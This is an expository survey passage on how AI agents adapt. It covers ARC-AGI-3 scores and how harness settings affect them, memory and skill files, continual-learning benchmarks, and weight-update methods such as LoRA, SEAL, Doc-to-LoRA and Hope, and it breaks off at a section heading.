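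ARC Prize also limits the credit for beating the human figure, and no game score can exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a model completes three of five levels, matching the human figure on the first two and taking twice as many actions on the third. Its score is $(1+2+3\times 0.25)/15$, or 25%. A model that needs five times as many actions as people earns 4% on a level, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at that point to save money.

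The squaring is meant to give less credit to brute force, which had done well in a 2025 trial competition. The winning entry used a small network to learn which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those actions as possible.

The score measures sample efficiency, and the game gives the player no demonstrations or help. Since a model plays each game only once, one that does well shows something close to a general ability to adapt, even though it learns a good deal between the first level and the last.

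### What a human score means

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. A game qualified if at least two of them completed every level on their first playthrough, so the claim that humans solve 100% of the games again applies to the testers as a group. The human figure for each level is the median number of actions taken by the testers who completed it.

Someone who gives up halfway through a game earns nothing for the remaining levels, so the average person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The hidden games are harder, so a model that scored 48% on them would probably be ahead of the average tester.

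### From half a percent to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. That score was measured against the second-best of ten human testers. ARC Prize's April revision used the median tester, a less strict standard, and ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%.

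By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, at the only reasoning setting ARC Prize had time to test. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under comparable conditions.

Part of the early difficulty may have been seeing the games rather than learning them. *DiG-bench* (2026), a separate benchmark about discovering the rules of games, rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the model family that had scored 0.40% on the hidden games after the rescoring, cleared every level of all five. However, the text versions may have been easier because they could not preserve all the spatial logic, and the games came from the easier, public set.

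*ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view, that perception was not the obstacle. It cites a variant of one public game in which Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when it used a harness built at Duke University. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. But this harness let the model run programs on its record of earlier screens, which would help with perception too. In another public game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness's designers had worked with a few public games in mind, so they had done some of the adaptation themselves.

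As with the coloured puzzles, preparation probably explains some of the later rise. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain, but The Decoder suggests that the company could have used reinforcement learning on similar puzzles to reward exploration, rule discovery and self-correction. That would be much the same approach as AdA's, with a language model in place of the earlier network. Such a model would already have practised exploring coloured grids, though each hidden game would still be new to it.

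### Two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished much longer commercial video games. ARC Prize's earlier study of failed games, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, prompted OpenAI's researchers to look through the model's attempts, and they traced much of its confusion to the official harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record held no more than about 40 screens, while one level of a public game takes people about 50 actions.

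OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings of its API turned on. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of dropping it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and it comes from the public set, but the runs with and without these settings used the same model and games.

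Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that every customer can use if companies report them along with the cost, but he concedes that different settings make models harder to compare.

ARC Prize now publishes two scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a Standard harness, which carries forward the notes that a model chooses to write, and a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games differ enormously between them:

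| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes scores from the two harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

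### Where the adaptation happens

Astra had the same weights in both columns, and ARC Prize states that the Standard harness provides everything a player needs to solve the games. The columns differ in how much of the model's earlier work is still available at the next move. In terms of the meta-reinforcement-learning objective, the Standard harness discards much of the memory $h$ at every step and relies on the model to write itself a note.

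The weights evidently contain a good general procedure for exploring, since Astra reached 99.9% once it had the memory. But what Astra learns about a particular game exists only in the material it carries along. If most of that material disappears, the model has to relearn much of the game, and more reasoning per move makes up for only part of the loss. According to The Next Web, Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

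The bottom row also suggests that preserved reasoning does not explain all of the adapter's benefit. With reasoning turned off, there should be little to preserve, yet the adapter still raises the score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain presumably comes from keeping a usable record of the play itself.

Another odd result is that Astra does better on the Standard harness without reasoning than with low reasoning effort. This is possibly because a model without a private channel does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, some of that thinking would move to the private channel and be lost. ARC Prize doesn't discuss this, and the difference could have another cause.

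Which score is more appropriate depends on the question. ARC Prize believes that a future general system should manage with the Standard harness, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill for an office agent that works over many sessions. But the human testers could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next, so the adapter is the fairer comparison for the narrower question of whether a model can learn a new game as people do. The adapter adds no knowledge of the games, so it isn't outside help in the way that a designer's strategy would be.

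### How Astra plays

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize finds that results are close to all-or-nothing, because once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

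Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It records objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invents for the game. One entry is a plan to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2, and then shorten the first to length 1. Another lists the turn, the player's position, the direction it faces, and that it carries nothing. The notes serve as a small model of the game, in which Astra can test a plan without using any actions.

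In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code. In a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for the rules of combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened, so it could notice when its picture of the game was wrong. This is the same cycle of proposing and checking that solved the coloured puzzles, except that the model has to produce the evidence itself. The testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize credits the result to the model and its software together.

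Researchers have begun to study this approach directly. *Schema* (2026) presents an agent that builds programs to model unknown environments. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) examines whether a coding agent needs such programs, and whether it needs to simplify and check them. Both papers use the 25 public games, which ARC Prize rejects as a measure of progress towards AGI because a system's designers may have studied them. Comparisons between versions of the same agent on these games are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

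Astra's results leave little doubt that a network with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar game by trial and error, at least when the game is of this type. The games always respond the same way to the same action, each has a definite goal, and a mistake only adds extra moves. The accounting program might meet the first two conditions, but it would not meet the third once it handled real payments. ARC-AGI-3 also scores each game separately, so it doesn't measure whether playing nine games helps a model play a tenth.

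## Keeping what was learned in notes and skill files

An agent with fixed weights loses what it learned on one job when its context window is cleared. If it spent Monday finding out how an old accounting program behaves, it has to find out again on Tuesday. The usual remedy is external memory, meaning files or a database outside the model that the agent writes to during one job and reads during a later one. Because the weights don't change, new lessons can't overwrite old skills. The problems come instead from what the agent writes down and how it uses those notes later.

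### One lesson in five steps

Suppose the office agent has to find the command that closes the day. What it learns will help on Friday only if five steps succeed.

1. The agent *acts*, and something happens that is worth learning from. An agent that never looks at the ledger total has nothing to record.
2. It *judges* the outcome. If it also restarted the program before the total moved, it may credit the restart.
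3. It *writes* a note. "Click the fourth item in the second menu" fails as soon as the menu changes, while "always finish properly" is too vague to help.
4. It *retrieves* the note. Friday's job is credit notes, and a search for those may miss a file about invoices.
5. It *applies* the note. The developer may have changed the program since Monday, or the agent may read the note and carry on as before, as models on CL-bench did with rules they had listed themselves.

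If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the lesson gets through only 59% of the time.

Retrieval also gets harder as the store grows, and a note that isn't retrieved is no use. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) point out that old and new experiences compete for space in a limited context window, so the conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones moves from the weights to the memory.

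### Voyager's library of programs

The classic example is Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making things from them. GPT-4 proposed a goal that suited the agent's surroundings and the items it had, then wrote a short program to achieve it. The agent ran the program, and GPT-4 revised it using error messages and the state of the game. A separate call to GPT-4 checked whether the agent had reached the goal. If so, Voyager stored the program with a description of what the program did.

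For a later goal, Voyager looked up the programs with the most similar descriptions and put them in GPT-4's context window. New programs could call old ones, so a program for mining iron could use an earlier one for making a pickaxe. The library also helped Voyager in a new Minecraft world with goals it hadn't pursued before. Without the separate check for success, Voyager discovered far fewer kinds of items.

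Minecraft makes most of the five steps easy. A faulty program usually fails quickly and visibly, failure does little harm, and the rules stay the same. GPT-4's training data also included a good deal about the game, and the designers supplied the commands its programs could use. Voyager is therefore good evidence that an agent can accumulate skills without changing its weights, but weaker evidence that it could do so in unfamiliar work.

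Other agents stored lessons as text. *CLIN* (2023) describes one that carried out tasks such as growing a plant in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment. In new environments, its memory from earlier work raised its first-attempt score by 4 points, and updating the memory during further attempts added another 17, so most of the benefit still came from practice there. On new tasks, the memory from earlier work added 13 points and the updates added another 7.

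### Skill files and rewritten prompts

A skill file is a more general version of Voyager's stored program. In the common format, each skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. SKILL.md starts with a name and a one-line description. The agent can read the descriptions and load a skill's full instructions only when that skill seems relevant, so a large collection takes up little of the context window.

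ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, maintains a "playbook" of separate short entries. One call to a language model attempts a task, a second identifies what went right or wrong, and a third turns those lessons into additions or edits to the playbook. The entries are separate because a model that repeatedly rewrites one long document tends to shorten it and lose useful details. For the office agent, ACE might add an entry about closing the day without changing the one about supplier codes.

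GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced the same year as a rival to reinforcement learning, instead improves a prompt before the agent starts work. It runs the current prompt on practice tasks, then has a language model read the records and scores and propose a better prompt. It keeps several candidates rather than only the one with the highest average. Suppose one prompt gets 80% of invoices and 40% of credit notes right, and another gets 50% and 60%. The first has the better average, but the second may contain a useful instruction about credit notes, so GEPA keeps both as starting points for further changes.

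GEPA therefore needs practice tasks and a way to score them, so it is further from a general ability to adapt than notes an agent makes while working. Later changes can also undo earlier gains. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, a technical report from the company RELAI, Wang (2026) found that successive gains added up only when the procedure checked that a change had not made earlier results worse.

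### Skills from experts and skills from agents

The February version of the *SkillsBench* benchmark (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of agent and model. Curated skills written by people raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves brought no benefit on average.

The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, such as analysing financial filings or scheduling a factory. Li and colleagues estimate that most would take a specialist between one and four hours. A test program checks the result. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. They tested self-written skills on only three of these combinations, where the scores fell below those of agents with no skills at all:

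| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The curated skills worked best when they contained a procedure the agents didn't know or didn't think to use. In one task, agents had to identify which river stations had flooded. Without a skill, they improvised statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified American hydrologists' standard method and the functions that implement it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7), with office work at 12.6. Skills of compact or standard length added about 20 points. The longest added only 0.7, but just five tasks had skills that long.

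These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see, because the designers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference and picked skills from the top quarter for quality. They also screened the task instructions for AI-generated text but not the skills, so the evidence doesn't show that the skills were "written by people". *SkillBuffBench* (2026), the design for a new benchmark, objects that most evidence for skills comes from agents with no memory that receive the right skill for the task, whereas a real agent has to choose from whatever its owner has installed.

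### What the self-written skills tested

The agents wrote their skills before attempting the task. In one session, an agent read the instruction, looked at the files and wrote a skill, under orders not to solve the task directly. A fresh session then tried to solve the task with that skill. The first session had no results to learn from, so it skipped the first two of the five steps. Its skill could contain little beyond what the model already knew or could see in the task files, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

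The drop of 8 to 11.5 points is more surprising. Li and colleagues looked through a small number of runs and found several causes:

- In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill it had been given.
- Claude Code's two sessions shared a single run, and in one case writing the skill used up the time for the task. The writer had already produced a correct answer, but saved it where it didn't count because its orders were not to solve the task.
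- One skill insisted that the measurements in a file were in millimetres. The solver trusted it and got a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The designers later changed this test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the failure was partly the test's fault.)

The first cause can't account for the whole drop, since an unopened skill should leave the score roughly unchanged. Missing runs could explain at most about three points for Gemini and one for the others, so part of the drop for Codex and Gemini remains unexplained.

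Curated skills are a form of outside help, so for a system meant to manage without such help, the 16.6-point gain from them is better read as an estimate of what the system loses when no expert has written anything for it. The other half of the experiment shows that an agent can't make up for this loss by writing its own instructions in advance. Whether it can learn from its own results is a separate question.

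Later studies have let agents do that, with better results. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) had an agent repair code over 12 rounds and propose skills as it went. The system tested each skill by running code, filed it under a family of tasks, and retrieved it only for that family. Across 27 task sequences, this agent scored 0.055 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than one that never updated its memory. When all the tasks shared one memory, it scored slightly lower than the agent without updates.

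*SCLATE* (2026) simulated 30 working days with ten models. For every model, each memory set-up beat the same harness without memory. But adding a separate memory system to the harness's own lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *ContinualSkillBench* gives agents chains of 100 related subtasks and finds that working through them in order generally helps, though the amount varies widely between models and fields.

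These results contradict the broad claim about self-written skills but not the experiment behind it, because the agents that produced them could see how earlier attempts had gone. Papers on several newer methods for improving skills also report scores on SkillsBench itself, but *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the task sets have changed between studies, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

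### Putting tasks in a useful order

Experience can help only if later tasks share something with earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two kinds of task sequence. In compositional sequences, a later task can reuse part of a solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from an earlier task. Naive sequences don't guarantee this overlap. The tasks cover coding, research and reasoning about language.

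The naive sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the compositional sequences showed more clearly which designs learned new things well. On naive sequences and on tasks held back for testing, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. A memory design that performs very well on a well-planned sequence may therefore do little for an office agent whose jobs arrive in no particular order. The researchers' own design, MemProbe, stores records of past work, general insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences before keeping them.

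Continual Learning Bench puts a hidden regularity into each sequence and then sometimes changes it. (It is a different test from Tencent's CL-bench, though they share an abbreviation.) Its six areas are programming, radio monitoring, disease studies, sales forecasting, poker and database querying. In the database area, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names and inconsistent price formats. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and scores higher the fewer it uses. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

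Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide the gain from experience by the room the agent had to improve:

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score with or without experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. In the earlier bank reconciliation example, the raw gains of 25 and 5 points become 42% and 33%, which are much closer because the rival agent had only 15 points left to gain.

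### Which memories helped

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of keeping experience. The simplest leaves the full history in the context window. Another has the model update its own notes in a notepad at each turn. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. Claude Code and Codex summarise their history as it grows. The table shows the results for the two models they tested most widely.

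| How the agent keeps experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
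| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using dedicated memory systems. It did outperform ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it on gain, and Claude Code came within the margin of error. No system achieved much more than a quarter of the available improvement.

Results also differed widely between areas, which the averages don't show. On sales forecasting, the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of any system. On poker, Sonnet 4.6 earned a total of 115 points with its notes and 317 without them. ACE gained almost nothing on radio monitoring, where the agent has to remember transmitters that have gone silent, but it had the highest score on programming.

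In two of the failures, the agent didn't use earlier evidence. In sales forecasting, an agent decided it had overpredicted one product, so it forecast flat sales for the next five years. After the next result, it decided it had underpredicted the same product and forecast growth of about 16% a year. It judged each outcome as though the earlier years hadn't happened. In the disease studies, an agent retrieved notes containing relevant evidence from earlier studies but didn't apply them. It dismissed the groups of patients missing from the current study as irrelevant and gave them all the same estimate.

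### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Asawa and colleagues divide the gain into two parts. *Plasticity* is the gain on problems after the agent has received some feedback about the current conditions. *Stability* is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent can use only its earlier experience.

Full histories and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 showed the most stability but adapted less well to new information. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with a full history, showed practically no stability, so their gains came almost entirely from repeated exposure to the same conditions. The formula weights each part by its share of the problems, and few problems come directly after a change, so stability scores will tend to be small. These scores measure whether old knowledge transfers to new conditions, not whether the agent could still do the original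 job if the old conditions returned.

*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) measures forgetting more directly. It adapts the software around a model rather than the model's weights, and compares a version that favours new learning with a more cautious one that gives higher priority to preserving earlier results. On a sequence of text tasks, the cautious version forgot slightly less (0.27 against 0.40 points) but ended with a much lower average (70.7% against 76.1%). On tasks with images as well as text, the cautious version forgot less and finished about one point ahead.

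### Whether context and notes are enough

The case for relying on such stores, called "prosaic continual learning", is that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, even if nobody finds a good way to change weights during use. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that it always keeps in its context window, and longer documentation that it can look up. When the developer releases a better model, that model inherits the files, tidies them and carries on.

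The argument comes with an illustrative calculation. Suppose a context window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of it, and each task leaves 1,000 tokens of notes. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days, by which time a new model may be available with a larger window or a better way of compressing notes. The position concedes that notes supply information rather than intelligence, which improves only with the next model. (Byrnes's objection that notes can't carry new concepts is a stronger version of the same limit.)

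It also concedes that current models aren't very good at writing or using notes, because a model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know. It proposes rewarding models in training when their notes help a fresh copy with similar tasks, and including unrelated tasks so that the copy learns when to ignore the notes. This targets the right problem, since irrelevant skills cancelled the benefit of a shared memory in code repair, but it is a sketch that its proponent has not tested.

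The results so far support the claim about context better than the claim about notes. Keeping the full history in context worked about as well as any other method on Continual Learning Bench, but a history can't grow for months if one task fills half the context window. Notes then have to replace it, and both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gained clearly less from a notepad than from the full history. Even the much stronger GPT-6 Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes.

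However, the gains in SCLATE were consistent, and many office jobs need a list of local rules more than a new way of thinking. With a note about closing the day, the office agent would not have to find the command again every morning, and a bookkeeper could read and correct the note. The position is already plausible for work like this, provided someone or something checks the notes. It remains a forecast for months of varied work, because the sequences on Continual Learning Bench contain at most 120 problems.

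*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) takes the opposite view, that stored notes are only the fast half of learning and that the slow half, consolidation, is missing. Consolidation would gradually turn individual experiences into lasting knowledge. The paper accepts that nobody yet knows how to check whether it produces generalisation or just memorised examples. The Continual Learning Bench results can't settle the disagreement, because Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the model's weights.

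## Changing the weights when a new skill is needed

Unlike notes and skill files, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the new skill is available in every session and takes up no room in the context window. The main difficulty is that the extra training can weaken the model's other skills.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

Fine-tuning repeats the small update of ordinary training, but it starts from a trained model and uses only the new material:

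$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new examples, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which that error rises fastest. The old tasks don't appear in the formula.

Suppose a tiny model predicts how many commands the office agent must give after filling in the last field of an invoice. The correct number is two in the popular accounting package and three in the old program. The model is $\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 for every invoice and $x_2$ is 1 for invoices in the popular package and 0 otherwise. Training on the popular package has left both weights at 1, so the model correctly predicts $1+1=2$ for that package but wrongly predicts 1 for the old program.

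The developer now fine-tunes on the old program alone, with a step size of 0.5. The error is $1-3=-2$. Since $x_2$ is 0, only $w_1$ changes, from 1 to 2, then to 2.5, and gradually towards 3. The model ends up predicting the correct value for the old program, but its prediction for the popular package rises from 2 to 4.

The model could have handled both tasks, because $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-1$ give the right answer in each. But the new examples never involve $w_2$, so training doesn't change it. Mixing in some invoices from the popular package would lead training to the shared solution. Developers do mix old material with new for this reason, but this works only if they have kept the old material and know which skills are at risk. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in toy models more than 35 years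 ago, and some evidence suggests it is worse in larger language models.

### Adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) avoids touching the old weights. The developer freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts that training adjusts:

$$W'=W+\alpha BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. At this rank, the adapter can change the output of $W$ in at most eight independent directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that change.

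In the tiny model, an adapter for the old program would add 2 to $w_1$ and leave the original weights unchanged. With the adapter loaded, the model predicts 3 commands for the old program. Without it, the model still predicts 2 for the popular package.

If each program has its own adapter, nothing is lost as long as the system loads the right one for each job, which is the same retrieval problem that skill files have. If the developer instead trains one adapter on several programs in turn, learning the later ones can overwrite what the adapter learned about the earlier ones. Transformer's article compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for changing a recipe but would be a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

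### Training on one puzzle

Test-time training changes the weights for the input at hand. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes it as a special case of an older idea, fast weights, in which a system updates some of its parameters on only the most relevant data. Akyürek and colleagues applied it to the coloured ARC puzzles in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). The procedure goes roughly like this:

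1. The program makes extra examples from the puzzle's demonstration pairs by rotating, flipping or resizing the grids. Three pairs in four rotations, plus their mirror images, give 24 examples.
2. It fine-tunes the model briefly on these examples.
3. The adapted model draws the output for the test grid.
4. The program discards the weight changes before the next puzzle.

The extra examples must fit the rule. Turning a pair on its side is harmless if the rule is "keep the shape with a hole", but misleading if the rule is "drop every shape to the bottom". Akyürek and colleagues found that such updates, combined with the examples in the context window, worked better than the examples alone. The method helped end the long plateau on ARC-AGI-1. Learning one puzzle this way doesn't make the model forget what it knew before, but the model also doesn't keep what it learned for the next puzzle.

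### A model that writes its own training material

People chose the rotations and the training settings in that work. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let the model make these choices. Their system, SEAL, receives a passage or a puzzle and writes a "self-edit", which contains training material, training settings or both. A program fine-tunes the model accordingly and tests the result. SEAL tries several self-edits, keeps those that improved the score, and trains the model to write more like them.

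On ARC, a small model with a billion weights solved none of the chosen test puzzles from the examples in its context window. It was then trained using settings it chose itself, called self-edits. Without practice at choosing them, 20% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, and after practice 72.5% did. The test was small, with five self-edits for each of eight puzzles, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected only puzzles that the best human-designed settings could solve, so those settings scored 100%.

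The second test was about facts. A 7-billion-weight model had to answer questions about passages it could no longer see.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements about it | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements about it | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

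Training on the passage itself had almost no effect. The gains came from training on statements that follow from the passage. After two rounds of practice, the model was slightly better at writing these statements than GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) helps explain why the passage wasn't enough. Lampinen and colleagues found that models generally drew more flexible conclusions from information in the context window than from the same information supplied through training. Suppose the agent trains on the sentence "closing the day posts the entries". Training makes those words more likely in that order, which may do little for a question that starts from the other end, such as why the entries haven't been posted. An agent with the sentence in its context window can use it in either direction. But Zweiger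 and colleagues report that Lampinen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the implications of a fact can outperform in-context learning. Those implications have to be drawn first, and in SEAL the model does this while the passage is in its context window, so the lasting learning depends on how well the model can already use new material in context.

SEAL is slow because trying out one self-edit means fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes about 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage require 500 trials, or four to six hours if they run one at a time. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which are unlikely to exist for material such as the manual of a 1990s accounting program. Self-edits are also narrow in scope because, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, they can set training data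 and settings but not the update procedure.

When Zweiger and colleagues updated SEAL on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell but didn't collapse. These updates used low-rank adapters, so adapters alone don't prevent forgetting if each update builds on the last.

### From a document to an adapter in under a second

Context distillation is another way to move a document into the weights. One copy of the model answers questions with the document in its context window, and a second copy trains to give the same answers without it. This takes a fresh round of training for every document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network, a hypernetwork, to predict the outcome of that training. It learns the settings $\phi$ that make the following as small as possible:

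$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta+H_\phi(c)}(y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is a document, $x$ a question, $y$ an answer and $H_\phi(c)$ the adapter that the hypernetwork produces. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The model on the left is given the document, while the model on the right has only the adapter.

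After this preparation, the frozen language model reads a new document once. The hypernetwork turns the resulting activations into the matrices $A$ and $B$ for each layer. It processes long documents in pieces and joins the results into an adapter of higher rank. The language model then answers questions without the document. Charakorn and colleagues used a language model with 2 billion weights and a hypernetwork with 309 million. The results below are from a test with long documents, where 100% is the model's score when it could read the document.

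| Method | Relative score | Time per document | Extra memory for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 s | 7.8 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 85.7% | 0.2 s | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, layer by layer | 84.4% | 0.6 s | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 s | 79.4 GB |

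The top row shows an upper limit, since its method requires knowing the question in advance and so isn't practical. On shorter passages, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score the model gets when the passage is in its context.

The sub-second time excludes training the hypernetwork on millions of contexts. This training happens once, and the same hypernetwork then works for any new document. The base model forgets nothing in the usual sense, since removing the adapter restores it exactly. But Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that, with the adapter in place, the model may tend to answer every question as if it were about the document.

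The adapter learns to imitate the same model reading the same document. This saves memory and rereading, but gives no reason to expect new concepts. If Byrnes is right that a model with fixed weights can't understand linear algebra from textbooks in its context window, an adapter trained to copy that model's answers would copy its misunderstanding.

Later work has scaled the idea up. *Internalizer* (2026) produces adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, from documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With the adapter and only the document's true preceding tokens in context, the model predicts 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 points more than without the adapter. This result measures recitation, and the paper, which presents the system as a basis for further training, has not yet measured what the adapters add on real tasks. *Latent Merger* (2026) works on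 combining the adapters of several documents, which an agent with more than one manual would need. *vSFT* (2026) generates adapters repeatedly from a supervisor's spoken or written corrections, so a bookkeeper's "you forgot to close the day" could become a change in weights.

### Weights that change at different speeds

All these methods attach an updating procedure to an ordinary transformer. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, want to build the updating into the network. They compare a released language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who, like Drexler's expert, can't form lasting new memories. In their account, a transformer's attention layers adjust to every token but keep nothing once the context window is empty, its other layers hold long-term knowledge but never change in use, and no part of the network updates at a rate in between.

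The model Hope adds blocks of layers that update at different intervals. If the intervals are 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens, then while the model reads a 4,096-token manual, the first block updates 256 times, the second 16 times and the third once. The first block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. The third retains more, and the model can recover some of what the first block has lost from it.

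Hope learns from text as it reads, so it doesn't need a separate training run for each task, though more frequent updates need more computation. In one experiment, models learned Manchu and then Kalamang. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost much of their Manchu when they learned Kalamang. A version of Hope with memory that updates at three speeds scored nearly as well as it would have with one language alone.

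Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea already existed and that the method probably just makes the model forget "a little bit less". He noted that people still have to give the model neatly prepared data. The versions of Hope in the article had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, and nobody had tested whether they could learn new skills in realistic settings. Behrouz himself doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning.

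### Eight methods under one protocol

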